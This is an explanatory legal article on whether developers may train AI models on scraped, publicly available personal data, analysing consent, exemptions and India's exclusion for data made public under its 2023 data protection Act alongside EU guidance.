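# Training AI on Publicly Available Personal Data: Consent, Exemptions and Withdrawal in Data Protection Law

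## What the law asks before personal data from the web can train a model

Generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, learn patterns from very large collections of text and pictures. Developers copy much of this material from the open web. A good deal of it is about people, including their names, faces, jobs, quarrels and illnesses, and developers hardly ever asked those people for permission before copying it.

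Data protection law governs what organisations may do with personal data. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released. India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* became law in August of that year, but its main duties start only in May 2027. Canada, China, Brazil, South Korea, Singapore and Japan also have data protection laws. These eight jurisdictions differ on whether a developer may use a page simply because anyone can read it.

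Personal data is information about a living person who can be identified from it, either directly, by a name or face, or indirectly, by combining several details. That person is the data subject (in India, the "data principal"). The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller (in India, the "data fiduciary"), and it has most of the legal duties.

### From web page to trained model

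Scraping is the automated copying of information from websites. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for public consultation in July. The guidelines divide scraping into steps. An organisation decides what to collect and what to leave out, copies the pages to its own storage, cleans them, and arranges what remains into a usable dataset. It can limit collection to one language or topic, or it can let a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, run without limits. If it sets no limits, it will have little idea whose data it has collected.

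Many developers start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web snapshots, instead of crawling the web themselves. *CuraWeb* (2026), a dataset for language models, began with 184.9 billion raw documents from twelve years of those snapshots. Removing exact duplicates left 41.4 billion, and a blacklist of spam and adult sites reduced the total to 39.1 billion. Neither step addressed privacy. The web pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) is similar, with filters for language, quality and repetition, and a classifier for unsafe content.

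Developers who do filter for personal data often search for patterns. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) replaces email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders, and *The German Commons* (2025) also replaces bank card and account numbers, but neither replaces names. Filtering names requires care because some documents include them on purpose. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open language model, gives the example of a conference paper, which lists its authors' names and employers. The model's developers therefore judge personal data by the type of document it appears in.

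Cleaning still misses a lot of personal data. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images whose curators had tried to blur the faces. They found credit card and passport numbers. They also estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show people's résumés and that the blurring tool missed at least 100 million real faces.

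Next, during training, software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the dataset well. Deployment follows, when people type requests and the model answers them. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) found that models of all sizes repeat some personal information from their training data.

The law treats nearly all of this as processing. Under the European Union's regulation, processing means any operation on personal data, from collection and storage to use and erasure. India's definition lists almost the same operations but covers only those that are at least partly automated. The EDPB names extraction, cleaning, structuring and storing. It does not name drawing up the list of sites to visit, which makes sense because no personal data has been collected yet. Training on a dataset that contains personal data is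 a use of that data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) groups training with collection and preparation as the "development phase". Running the finished model is also processing whenever a request or an answer contains personal data. Whether the parameters themselves contain personal data is harder to determine, and the board wants authorities to decide this for each model.

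Data protection law still applies to a developer that filters personal data out of its training set. By the time a filter deletes a phone number, the developer has already collected and stored it, and deleting it is also processing.

### The questions, in order

A lawyer with a scraped dataset on the desk would work through these in sequence, because the answer to an early one can end the inquiry:

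1. Does the law cover this data and this company?
2. Does the company have a legal basis, meaning a ground in the law that permits the processing?
3. Do stricter rules apply because the data is sensitive?
4. What must the company tell people, and what rights do they have against it?
5. What happens afterwards, if someone objects or the training turns out to have been unlawful?

Whether a data protection law applies depends partly on geography. The GDPR applies to controllers with an establishment in the EU, and to foreign controllers that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. India's Act applies to processing abroad only where it relates to offering goods or services to people in India. A foreign laboratory that scrapes Indian pages but offers no goods or services there may therefore fall outside the Act.

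It also depends on who the controller is. If an AI developer hires a firm to scrape on its documented instructions, the EDPB would generally treat the developer as the controller and the firm as a processor. If the developer uses a dataset that someone else scraped, each is normally responsible for its own part. Responsibility can therefore spread widely. CommonPool's curators released a table of web links instead of the pictures, so anyone who wants the dataset must run a script that fetches the images again, and Hong and colleagues put the downloads at 2.2 million. Responsibility can also seem to fall on nobody. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset also released as links, one of its creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

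The European Union's data protection regulation prohibits processing data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and a few other matters unless one of ten exceptions applies. A developer who holds such data needs an exception as well as an ordinary legal basis. Such data is common in web text. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), on training medical language models, acknowledges that its three public web corpora may contain identifiable health information. The developers left the raw text unchanged, but in a separate rewriting step they had a language model replace non-medical identifying details with invented ones.

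Scraping is hardest to reconcile with the notice requirements in laws of this kind. Under the GDPR, a controller that did not get personal data from the data subject must still tell her who it is, what it is doing with the data, on what legal basis, and where the data came from. It may skip the individual message if sending one is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it must then publish the information. In one EDPB example, a developer who collects forum posts going back twenty years, with no direct identifiers and perhaps millions of writers, can rely on a public notice. In another, a developer who collects the recent discussions of a closed group of 5,000 people, with full names and email addresses, has to write to them. Notice helps people use their rights to see the data, correct it, have it erased, or object to its use.

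A person may withdraw consent or object long after a model has been trained on her data, and the EDPB concedes that personal data cannot easily be deleted from a trained model.

### Consent, and why a scraper can hardly get it

How difficult this is depends on where the data came from. The EDPB calls data first-party if the controller collected it from the data subjects themselves, and third-party if the controller got it elsewhere, such as from a data broker or by scraping. A social network that trains on its users' posts is using first-party data, while a rival that copies the same posts from the network's public pages is using third-party data. Only the network can show those users a notice and a button.

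The same post can contain first-party data about one person and third-party data about another. If a user writes about a friend, the network got the friend's data from the user. Under the board's wording, that makes it third-party data for the friend, even if she has an account on the same network.

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or another clear affirmative act. Thomas Helbing's *Consent (Article 4(11) GDPR)*, a commentary on the definition, explains that all these elements must be present. Silence, inactivity or a box that the company ticked in advance does not count as consent. To be specific, consent must be tied to a stated purpose. Whether it is freely given depends partly on whether the company withholds a service from people who refuse to provide data the service does not need.

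India's standard is similar. The Government of India's text adds the word "unconditional", requires a notice with or before the request, and limits consent to the data necessary for the purpose. In one of its illustrations, a telemedicine app asks for a user's phone contacts. She agrees, but her consent does not cover the contacts because the app does not need them. Under both laws, the controller must prove that it obtained consent, and the data subject can withdraw it at any time.

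Consent is hard to obtain for scraped data because a crawler has no dealings with the people whose data it copies. *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI*, an analysis of the Indian Act by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, calls it practically impossible to identify and contact them all. Some do not know that their data is online. Others published it themselves, which was a clear act but did not signify agreement to AI training. A developer who did collect a few million agreements would also need a record of each one. The EDPB concludes that scrapers most probably cannot rely on consent as a legal basis.

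Developers sometimes use "consent" to mean a website operator's permission to crawl. Operators use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, and *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model, discusses these files under the heading of consent. Its developers went further than most by applying the restrictions in force in January 2025 to pages that crawlers had copied years earlier. This respects the wishes of website operators, but the operator is usually not the data subject. Hong and colleagues distinguish the roles involved. When a photograph is posted online, the woman pictured is the data subject, the friend who posted it is the uploader, a photographer may own the copyright, and a company runs the site. Only the company writes the robots.txt file. The EDPB also states explicitly that the absence of such a file does not amount to consent.

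Opt-out tools have a similar weakness. The platform that distributes CommonPool lets people search for their data and ask for its removal, but this helps only those who already suspect they are in it. Other people have not consented merely because they didn't ask for removal.

### One ground of six, or the rule itself

Consent is one of six legal bases listed in the GDPR. The others are a contract with the data subject, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interest. The EDPB stresses that there is no hierarchy among them. A company that cannot get consent can look for another basis, and private scrapers usually turn to legitimate interest, which has its own three-part test.

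A consent-centred law makes consent the ordinary ground for processing personal data and lists every exception. India's law is the clearest example. It allows processing only with consent or for a closed list of "certain legitimate uses", such as medical emergencies and employment. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it has no equivalent of legitimate interest. Under such a law, a scraper that cannot get consent must show either that its activity is on the list or that consent was never required.

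A data protection law may contain both exclusions and exemptions. An exclusion takes data outside the law, so the law imposes no duties of notice or security and gives the data subject no rights. The GDPR excludes what individuals do in a purely personal or household activity, and India's Act excludes certain personal data that is already public. An exemption lifts some duties, often on conditions, but the law still applies. In Singapore, for example, public availability removes the need for consent but leaves the other duties in place. Under India's Act, a company that needs personal data to enforce a legal claim is exempt from most duties but must still protect the data against breaches.

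People use "exclusion" and "exemption" loosely. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the Indian rule on public data both an exclusion and a "blanket exemption". The important question is whether the rule leaves the data subject any protection to rely on.

### Five items about one woman

The differences between the laws are easier to see on concrete material. Suppose that a crawler has copied five things about the same woman, all of which identify her:

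- (a) a post on her own blog, open to everyone, about her new job;
- (b) a friend's public post that names her;
- (c) a court record with her name in it, which the court had a legal duty to publish;
- (d) a post of hers on a site that shows it only to people who log in;
- (e) a remark she made on a public forum about her own illness.

A pattern filter would probably let all five through, since none of them needs to contain a phone number or an email address.

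The blog post is the simplest case because she wrote it about herself and meant it for anyone to read. With the friend's post, the friend chose to publish, perhaps without telling her. The law required the court record to be published, whatever she or the court would have preferred. She also wrote the post behind the login, but for a smaller audience, and a scraper would need an account to reach it. The forum remark differs from the blog post only in its subject, her health.

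A crawler records hardly any of this. It stores the text and the address it came from. The developer would have to work out later who wrote each page, for which readers and under what duty. For *CuraWeb*, it would have to do so for 39.1 billion documents.

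## India's exclusion for personal data made public

Section 3(c)(ii) of the Indian Act excludes personal data that the data subject made public herself or that someone else made public because Indian law required it. Under the Act, a developer whose dataset contained only such data would need nobody's consent and would owe no duties to the people in it. The clause takes effect on 13 May 2027, together with the Act's main duties, so nobody has yet had to rely on it.

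### The words of the clause

The exclusion in the Government of India's text covers personal data "made or caused to be made publicly available" by the data subject or by any person required to make it public under a law "in force in India".

The exclusion depends on whether the data qualifies as public, whereas the neighbouring exclusion for household use depends on who is processing the data and why. Once data qualifies, recruiters, search engines and AI laboratories can all rely on the exclusion, however many pages they copy. Darugar and Rajkotwala note in *Publicly Available Data under the DPDP Act* that the clause has no limit on scale, purpose, duration or later use, and that the Act gives no reason for it.

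"Made" covers what a person publishes herself. "Caused to be made" must add something, presumably publication through someone else, as when she sends a newspaper a letter to print. The Act does not define the phrase. Kaur and Thakare, two law students who argue that the clause is unconstitutional, ask whether it requires intention, or even knowledge. Their examples are a woman whose friend tags her in a public photo and a man named in the public minutes of a meeting he attended. Both people caused the publication in a loose sense, since she stood in front of the camera and he went to the meeting. But if that were enough, almost any mention of a person would qualify, and it would hardly matter who had published it. A court would therefore have good reason to require a more deliberate act.

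The part of the clause about legal duty is narrow. The duty must come from Indian law, so an Indian developer that copies company filings from a British register cannot use this part. Permission to publish is not enough. The duty must also cover "such personal data", which suggests that if a court has to publish a judgment and carelessly leaves in a witness's phone number, the Act still applies to the number.

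The Act illustrates the clause with a single example. X, a blogger, makes her personal data public on social media "while blogging her views", and the provisions of the Act do not apply. X disclosed the data incidentally while writing about her opinions, so the clause does not seem to require that she wanted to give it away. The exclusion also removes all of the Act's duties for such data. X cannot complain to the Data Protection Board, the new regulator. A company could compile a million posts like hers into profiles, and if a hacker stole them, the Act would not require the company to tell her.

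### The five items under the clause

Item (a), the woman's blog post about her new job, falls outside the Act because it matches the Act's own illustration in everything but topic. If the post also names her new manager, the Act still covers the manager's data, because the manager did not publish it. The exclusion applies to each person separately, so the Act can cover some of the personal data on a page and not the rest.

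The Act still covers the friend's post, item (b), unless the woman caused it, for instance by asking the friend to announce her news. The Future of Privacy Forum also reads the clause to mean that data other people share on blogs, on social media or in public directories remains subject to the Act. This matters a great deal for training data because so much writing about people is by others. The same rule applies to news reports, reviews, biographies and gossip. The friend may be exempt under the exclusion for personal or domestic purposes, but a company that copies her post has no such purpose.

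The exclusion covers the court record, item (c), if Indian law obliged the court to publish it. Laws that require publication have a purpose, such as letting the public see how courts decide cases, but the clause does not limit later use to that purpose. Kaur and Thakare draw a comparison with American land records, which offices digitised for convenience. Commercial firms then traded the data for marketing and profiling.

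Item (d), the post behind a login, is the hardest of the five. The woman published it, but perhaps not "publicly", a word that neither the Act nor its rules define. If anyone can open an account in a minute, a developer can argue that the login is a formality, but that argument is much weaker if a moderator approves each member. Darugar and Rajkotwala want the Board to ask whether the person made a meaningful choice to go public, not merely whether the page was technically visible. She chose a site that shows posts only to members, so under their test the Act probably still covers the post.

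The forum remark about her illness, item (e), falls outside the Act for the same reason as the blog post. The clause treats information about her health the same way as information about her job.

### Deleted, leaked, public by default, copied

Suppose the woman deletes her blog post a year after a crawler copied it. The words "is made" publicly available could describe a lasting state, which ended when she took the post down, or a single act, which she cannot undo. The Future of Privacy Forum raised this problem but did not answer it. The illustration, in which X "has publicly made available" her data, suggests a single act, which favours the developer. Darugar and Rajkotwala want the Board to resist that result, so that a person does not permanently lose her protection through a brief or unintended exposure. The date of copying may matter too. A developer that copied the post while it was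 up has a better case than one that takes it from an archive years later, when it is public only because the archive kept it.

If a hacker posts a clinic's patient list, anyone can read it, but the exclusion doesn't apply because neither the patients nor anyone with a duty to publish the list made it public. The Act still covers the list however many sites repost it, and the clause has no exception for a developer that didn't know where it came from. India Briefing, a business advisory publication, makes the general point that the statutory test is narrower than whether information can be found online.

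On some platforms a new profile is public until the user changes a setting. The Act's illustration mentions social media but not settings, so it does not settle whether a user who enters her employer and home town and leaves the default unchanged has made that data public. Consent under the Act requires a clear affirmative action, so leaving the default unchanged could never count as agreeing to AI training. Yet if it counts as making her data public, nobody needs her consent. Kaur and Thakare fear that companies would then design services to draw people into exposing their data. That is a strong reason to read the clause narrowly, although its wording does not require this.

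The Act's definition of "data principal" includes the parents of anyone under eighteen. A mother who posts her son's photographs on an open page may therefore count as the data principal who made them public, and on that reading the Act does not cover them, even though he did not choose to publish them. The definition also includes the guardian of a person with a disability, but it requires the guardian to be acting on that person's behalf. It sets no such condition for parents.

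Finally, a commercial website with no duty to publish anything may copy a judgment that a court had to publish. The copy is outside the Act if the exclusion depends on where the data first became public, but within it if each publication is assessed separately. The Act defines data as "a representation of information", which gives a developer some support for arguing that a word-for-word copy is excluded, because it is the same representation the court published. A newspaper's retelling of the case is a different representation, and no law required the newspaper to write it.

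### Who has to prove who published it

Where a company relies on consent, section 6(10) requires the company to prove it. The Act has no matching rule for section 3(c)(ii). A developer could argue that a person who complains must first show that the Act applies, and so must prove that she did *not* publish the data. She would then have to prove a negative about a dataset she has never seen. The Board or a court seems more likely to follow the usual principle that whoever relies on an exception must prove that it applies. The developer is also better placed to do so, since it chose the sources and only it can identify them.

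The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), whose members include large technology companies, has assumed that companies must determine whether people published their data voluntarily. In August 2025 it complained to the government that this was "practically unfeasible", according to Inc42's *IAMAI Flags Concerns Over DPDP Act Clause Impacting AI Model Training*. India Briefing advises companies to record how each source became public and why they think the exclusion applies. A crawler that stores only text and web addresses does not record this information.

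### Is scraping for training therefore free?

From the clause it is a short step to the view that anyone may train on the Indian web. Laid out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The Act does not apply to personal data that the data subject, or someone under an Indian legal duty, made public.
2. Personal data on the open web is data of that kind.
3. Copying it in bulk, combining it and training on it do not bring it back under the Act.
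4. No other Indian law stands in the way.

If all four hold, a developer may scrape and train without asking anyone.

Premise 1 is the law as Parliament enacted it. The objection to it is constitutional, so the premise holds unless a court accepts that objection.

Premise 2 is false because the Act covers the friend's post and the leaked patient list, even though both are on the open web. A developer could make the premise true by keeping only pages that qualify for the exclusion, but it would have to sort the pages, which IAMAI called unfeasible.

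India Briefing observes that nothing in India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act expressly ends the exclusion for personal data made public when a company aggregates the data, builds profiles from it or uses it for AI. Darugar and Rajkotwala object that many AI projects mix excluded data with other personal data. They argue that the Act applies to the processing of that other data, even if the rest of the dataset is public. They call this "re-entry", but concede that the term is their own description and not settled doctrine. The public data remains outside the Act, but a developer that cannot tell the two kinds apart has to treat the whole dataset as covered.

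Darugar and Rajkotwala warn that AI systems can combine scattered public facts to reveal a person's politics or health. If a system infers from a woman's posts that she is probably pregnant, that inference is also personal data, and she never published it, so the Act may cover it even if the posts are excluded. This would not stop the training, but the Act could apply to what a company later does with the model.

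On premise 4, India Briefing lists website terms, intellectual property, confidentiality and the law on unauthorised access to computers, which is section 43 of the Information Technology Act, 2000. Ayush Sahay, a lawyer writing for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, argues that section 43 penalises unauthorised access and does not address the scraping of openly visible sites. On his reading, scraping item (d), which requires an account, carries more legal risk under section 43 than scraping the open blog. Shaharbanu, in *Legality of data scraping under Indian law*, calls the legal status of scraping uncertain and reports that courts have so far treated it mainly as an intellectual property question.

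The argument for a general licence fails, mostly at premise 2, but a narrower licence survives. A developer has a good argument that the Act does not apply to its training if it chooses its sources carefully and can trace each one to the data subject or to a legal duty. Sahay describes a research collective that planned a multilingual model to answer questions about the debates of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, and of the assembly that framed the Constitution. Official transcripts are about as favourable a source as a developer could find, but the collective was still unsure of its legal position, largely because of what a minister had told Parliament.

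### What ministers have told Parliament

The IAPP article reports that in August 2024 Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for information technology, told the upper house that scraping public user data is subject to the Act, including its consent requirement. He gave a similar answer on 7 February 2025, in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Web Scraping for Training AI Models* (2025). When a member asked how the government prevents social media companies from misusing scraped public data to train AI, Prasada replied that section 43 penalises unauthorised access, that separate rules require platforms to guard against it, and that the data protection Act obliges organisations engaged in "web scraping of publicly available user data" to obtain consent for specified purposes. He mentioned penalties of up to ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees) but not section 3(c)(ii).

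Ashwini Vaishnaw, the senior minister, made an even broader statement in December 2025. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, quotes him telling the lower house that under the Act "anybody who uses personal data of any user" would have to obtain consent.

A minister's reply cannot add a duty that the statute leaves out, and it does not bind a court. Indian courts sometimes look at what a minister said when introducing a bill to learn what an unclear provision was meant to achieve, but these replies came a year or more after Parliament passed the Act. The provision is also clear about the blogger's own posts, since the Act's illustration covers them. Darugar and Rajkotwala write that the government's position "sits uneasily" with the text.

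Prasada's answers are partly right if "publicly available" has its everyday meaning, which includes the friend's post and the leaked file. Scraping either one does require consent or another ground in the Act, so on that reading he was right about a large share of the web, though still wrong about the blogger. His answers also have some practical weight because the central government appoints the Board's members and can refer cases to it. A developer would be unwise to ignore how the ministry reads the Act, even though the Act requires the Board to be independent.

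In March 2026 the Home Ministry took a different position, telling a parliamentary committee that security agencies never violate privacy when they scrape public pages, because they collect no personal information. But The Federal's *Web scraping of public data does not violate privacy, says Home Ministry* reports that the ministry also said scrapers can extract names, phone numbers and images. The Act does not support the idea that information stops being personal once it is public. If publication had that effect, the Act would not need section 3(c)(ii), which excludes *personal data* that someone has made public. State agencies may have separate exemptions.

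In a dispute over journalism, officials' statements have also differed from the statute. The Hitavada's *Newsrooms, journalists not covered under DPDP Act, say Govt sources* (2026) quotes officials who said in November that news organisations are not data fiduciaries, a term they applied to banks, insurers and the like. The statutory definition covers any person who determines the purpose and means of processing, which a newspaper does whenever it decides to investigate someone. Even if the officials were right, their view would not help anyone who scrapes news articles, because scrapers make their own decisions about the articles they copy.

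### The industry's request, and the response so far

In its August 2025 submission, IAMAI argued that the clause is too narrow and too vague for AI developers. It said that tracing who published what is difficult, and that data someone was legally required to publish may be republished elsewhere long afterwards by people who had no such duty. It added that the cost of checking would hurt startups most.

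IAMAI wanted Parliament to amend the Act so that developers could train and fine-tune models on publicly available personal data. Until then, it suggested, the government could use section 17(5) to exempt chosen companies or classes of company from any provision for a limited period. Business Today's *IAMAI seeks exemption for AI firms from certain data privacy rules* (2025) quotes the proposal, which would cover companies "processing personal data solely for training or fine-tuning of AI models". This wording goes well beyond the complaint because it is not limited to public data, so it would seem to cover customer records and private messages too. The word "solely" is also awkward, since most companies train a model in order to deploy it.

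Inc42 reports that two IAMAI members, the telecoms operator Reliance Jio and the broadcaster Culver Max Entertainment, dissented from the submission, but it does not describe their views. In the same week, India's national payments body, Google Pay, PhonePe and Amazon Pay sought similar relief for digital payments under section 17(5).

Sahay also favours using that power, but would give startups and researchers relief only for a fixed time, and only if they kept data secure and used it for a stated purpose. Developers would also have to disclose the categories of data they train on. The power itself may be legally insecure. Anandan (2026), in *India’s GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked*, counts it among the sweeping government powers in a law whose exemptions the Supreme Court is now reviewing.

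The government does not appear to have answered IAMAI publicly. The final rules of November 2025 left section 3(c)(ii) undefined, and a month later Vaishnaw told Parliament that consent is required. *Sources and verification*, a register of official documents kept by the compliance vendor Mynd Solution, listed no official FAQ on the clause and no amendment to it as of 9 September 2026. It did list four pending amendment bills from private members, but such bills rarely pass in India. According to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026), an order issued under the Act's power to remove difficulties deals with data audits and with consent for children and people with disabilities, not with this clause.

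*India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government published a draft plan to supply AI developers with data through secure environments with privacy safeguards. A plan for sharing data cannot change what section 3(c)(ii) means for the open web. Vaishnaw has also said that the government is open to amending the Act, but he was speaking about press freedom. *DPDP Act does not curtail freedom of press* (Kumar, 2026) reports that he made the remark a day after an association of 21 mainstream news outlets challenged the Act in the Supreme Court.

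As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the clause, which is not yet in force. There is also no working regulator to issue guidance. Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, describes the Board as "established in law, absent in fact", although courts have begun to refer litigants to it. The government advertised for a chairperson and members in May 2026, and Mynd Solution could find no website for the Board four months later.

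### The constitutional objection

In 2017 nine judges of the Supreme Court held in *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* that privacy is a fundamental right and that the state must enact effective data protection legislation. A restriction on privacy must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be proportionate. It is proportionate if it is necessary, if nothing less intrusive would do, and if it strikes a fair balance. Kaur and Thakare argue that section 3(c)(ii) fails this test.

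On legality, they say that a person cannot tell from the word "caused" when she loses her rights, and that companies will interpret it in their own favour. They cite *Shreya Singhal* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a provision for vagueness. They accept that the state may have a legitimate aim, such as encouraging AI or reducing businesses' costs. On necessity, they point to laws elsewhere that restrict people's rights less. The GDPR still covers public data and weighs the company's interest against the person's. California excludes some public data, but only if it comes from government records or the business reasonably believes that the person meant the public to see it. On the balance of interests, they say that the individual bears the whole risk of misuse.

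The vagueness argument is weaker. *Shreya Singhal* concerned a criminal offence that people could commit by posting online, and courts are strictest about vague words when someone may go to prison for misreading them. "Caused" is an ordinary legal word that judges can narrow, for example by requiring a deliberate act. The comparison with California also helps the government more than the two authors allow, because California's exclusion also depends on official records and on what people chose to make public, though it is better drafted, especially for posts with a restricted audience.

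A defender of the clause can argue more strongly that it is necessary. The GDPR can cover public data because it offers legitimate interest as an alternative to consent, which India's Act does not. Without section 3(c)(ii), a company that wanted to index or quote X's public blog would generally need her consent, which would burden ordinary speech as well as AI. The government could add that the clause does not itself authorise any intrusion. It leaves X's public posts as they were before the Act, when no data protection statute of this kind covered them.

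That reply explains why Parliament might lift the need for consent, but not why it also lifted security, correction and every other duty, when Singapore lifts only consent for public data. The removal of every duty is the hardest part of the exclusion to defend. The reply also does not fully meet the holding that the state must provide effective protection, though the judges left Parliament a good deal of room to decide how.

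Even so, a court need not strike the clause down. Darugar and Rajkotwala hold that *Puttaswamy* does not allow anyone to disregard a clear exclusion, and that courts and the Board must apply it, while reading it narrowly, until the Supreme Court rules otherwise. Courts and the Board could decide that a person who leaves a default public setting unchanged has not made her data public, and that a woman who is tagged has not caused hers to be made public, but they could not bring posts that a person deliberately made public back under the Act. Darugar and Rajkotwala conclude that Parliament would have to enact any new limit on a developer that trains only on such data.

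## Indian obligations when the exclusion does not apply

India's Act normally covers the friend's public post about the woman, item (b). Once the main duties start in May 2027, a developer will need the woman's consent, or one of the "certain legitimate uses" in section 7, to copy the post. Section 4 of the Act also requires a lawful purpose, but any purpose qualifies unless a law expressly forbids it.

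### Asking the woman

The *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*, made under the Act by India's electronics and IT ministry (MeitY), set out what the notice given with a request for consent must contain. The notice must make sense on its own, itemise the personal data, and state the purpose of the processing and the service or use it will make possible. It must also link to a page where the person can withdraw consent, use their other rights and complain to the Data Protection Board. Section 5 of the Act lets them read the notice in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the Constitution.

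A developer holding the friend's post has a name and a few sentences. To send the notice, it would have to work out which person of that name the friend meant and collect more data about her to find an address. The request would also come too late, because copying the post already required a legal basis. The friend cannot consent for her, because consent has to come from the person the data is about.

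Complying is even harder with children's data. If the friend also mentions the woman's ten-year-old son, section 9 requires the developer to get a parent's verifiable consent before processing any data about him, and to check that the parent is an identifiable adult. A crawler collects data without determining anyone's age, so the developer may not know when these duties apply.

India is introducing consent managers, but they will not help scrapers much. A consent manager is a registered company whose platform lets people give, review and withdraw consent to many organisations in one place. *DPDP Dilemma* (Verma, 2026) dates the start of registration to 13 November 2026. The platform connects people who have signed up with companies that have joined. A bank could use it to ask its own customers about AI training, but a developer could not use it to identify the woman in the post.

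The Act also makes no allowance for data that a company scraped before the duties began. Section 5(2) lets a company that obtained consent earlier keep processing the data until the person withdraws consent, provided it sends her a notice, but this does not cover data collected without consent. Storage counts as processing, so a developer that still has the friend's post on its servers on 13 May 2027 will apparently need a legal basis for keeping it, even if it copied the post in 2022.

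### The closed list in section 7

Most of the legitimate uses concern the state or an emergency: public benefits and functions, legal duties to give the state information, court orders, medical emergencies, epidemics and disasters. Another covers employment. A government department might be able to rely on one of these uses to train a model for running a benefits scheme, but a company training a general chatbot cannot.

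The company also cannot rely on legitimate interest, because the Act has no such ground. Under the GDPR, it could strengthen its case on that ground by removing names, limiting its sources or offering an opt-out. In India, these measures would not give it a legal basis for copying the friend's post, even if the post were harmless and the model useful. Careful handling could still reduce a penalty.

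Section 7(a) lets a company use personal data that the data subject "voluntarily provided" to it, for the purpose for which she provided it, as long as she has not indicated that she objects. She does not have to take the clear affirmative act that ordinary consent requires. The developer cannot rely on section 7(a) because the woman gave it no data. The social network received the post directly from the friend, but it cannot rely on section 7(a) for the woman's data in the post either, because she did not provide it.

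The friend's own data in the post is a closer case for the network because she provided it, but she did so to publish a post. The Act's illustrations suggest that the purpose is narrow. A pharmacy may use a customer's number to send the receipt she asked for, and an estate broker must stop using a client's details once she no longer wants help. Section 7(a) would fit when someone sends voice recordings to a project that has told her it is building a speech model. It fits much less well when a company trains on a question that someone typed into its chatbot to get an answer.

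A court would have good reason to reject the argument that a company can rely on section 7(a) by mentioning training in its notice and treating silence as acceptance. The argument has some support, because the Act defines "specified purpose" as the purpose stated in the notice, which the company writes. But accepting it would let companies avoid section 6's requirement of an affirmative act by choosing section 7(a) instead, leaving little of section 6.

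### Is training a model research?

Section 17(2)(b) is a scraper's best way to avoid these obligations. Under it, none of the Act applies to processing that is necessary for research, archiving or statistical purposes, provided that nobody uses the personal data to take a decision specific to a data subject and the processing meets the standards in the 2025 Rules.

The Act does not define research, confine it to universities or exclude for-profit work. A developer can also argue that training is statistical in the technical sense, because software estimates parameters from billions of examples and is not aimed at any one person. But most commercial data analysis is statistical in that sense, so if a statistical method were enough to qualify, the exemption would cover much of what the consent rule is meant to control. It is more natural to read the exemption as depending on the purpose of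 the processing. On that reading, a team studying how often models repeat people's names is doing research, while a company building an assistant to sell is mainly building a product. An openly published model falls somewhere in between, especially if academics build it and others use it commercially.

The condition about decisions is also a problem for general-purpose models. If a recruiter asks a chatbot about the woman and the answer draws on the friend's post, her data has contributed to a decision about her. A developer can forbid such uses in its licence, which would help to show its intent, but a developer that markets its model for screening job applicants would struggle to claim the exemption. Rule 16 of MeitY's text does not repeat this condition, but the condition still applies because rules must be consistent with the Act.

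The standards would rule out an unlimited crawl. The developer must process data lawfully, use only the data it needs and keep it only as long as the purpose requires. It must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the data is complete, accurate and consistent, which would be hard to do with twenty years of forum posts. It must also protect the data and remain accountable for meeting the standards. It need not tell the people concerned, because the schedule's only notice duty applies to state benefits and services. They may therefore never learn that a project meeting every condition used their posts.

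### Exemptions the government could grant

Section 17(3) allows the government to exempt chosen companies, including startups, from several duties, taking into account the volume and nature of the data they process. These are the duties to give notice, keep data accurate, erase it and give people access to it, along with the extra obligations of large or risky companies. But the subsection does not exempt them from section 4 or section 6. It is therefore of little use to a scraper, because an exempted startup would still need consent or a legitimate use before copying the friend's post.

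Section 17(5), which IAMAI asked the government to use, lets it suspend any provision of the Act, including the requirement for a legal basis. The government can use this power only within five years of commencement. Because the Act counts commencement from the day each provision takes effect, that period should run from May 2027 to May 2032. An exemption granted in early 2032 could last well beyond that year, because the deadline applies only to granting it. The subsection does not require the government to impose safeguards in return.

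### Developers outside India

The Act applies to processing inside India whatever the company's nationality, so it covers a foreign laboratory that rents an Indian data centre for crawling or training. Under section 3(b), it applies to processing abroad only if the processing is connected with "any activity related to offering of goods or services" to people in India.

A laboratory in California that sells chatbot subscriptions in India plainly offers a service there. It is less clear whether its training is connected with that offer, but the wording of section 3(b) is loose enough to include training, since there would be no service to offer without it. The laboratory could object that it trains one model for the whole world, perhaps before deciding to launch in India, and that the section covers only its Indian customers' data, but the loose wording defeats that argument. Only a laboratory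 with no Indian business can be fairly confident of staying outside the Act.

Section 17(1)(d) also exempts Indian contractors from most duties, including the need for consent, when they process data about people outside India for a foreign client. They must still keep the data secure. A firm in Bengaluru could clean scraped text about Canadians for an American laboratory under this exemption. If the text also named people in India, the exemption would not cover their data.

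### What applies now, and what a breach may cost

As of December 2026, hardly any of these obligations bind scrapers. The definitions, the provisions setting up the Board and the government's rule-making powers took effect in November 2025, and consent manager registration followed a year later. The wider duties and penalties start on 13 May 2027, according to *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026).

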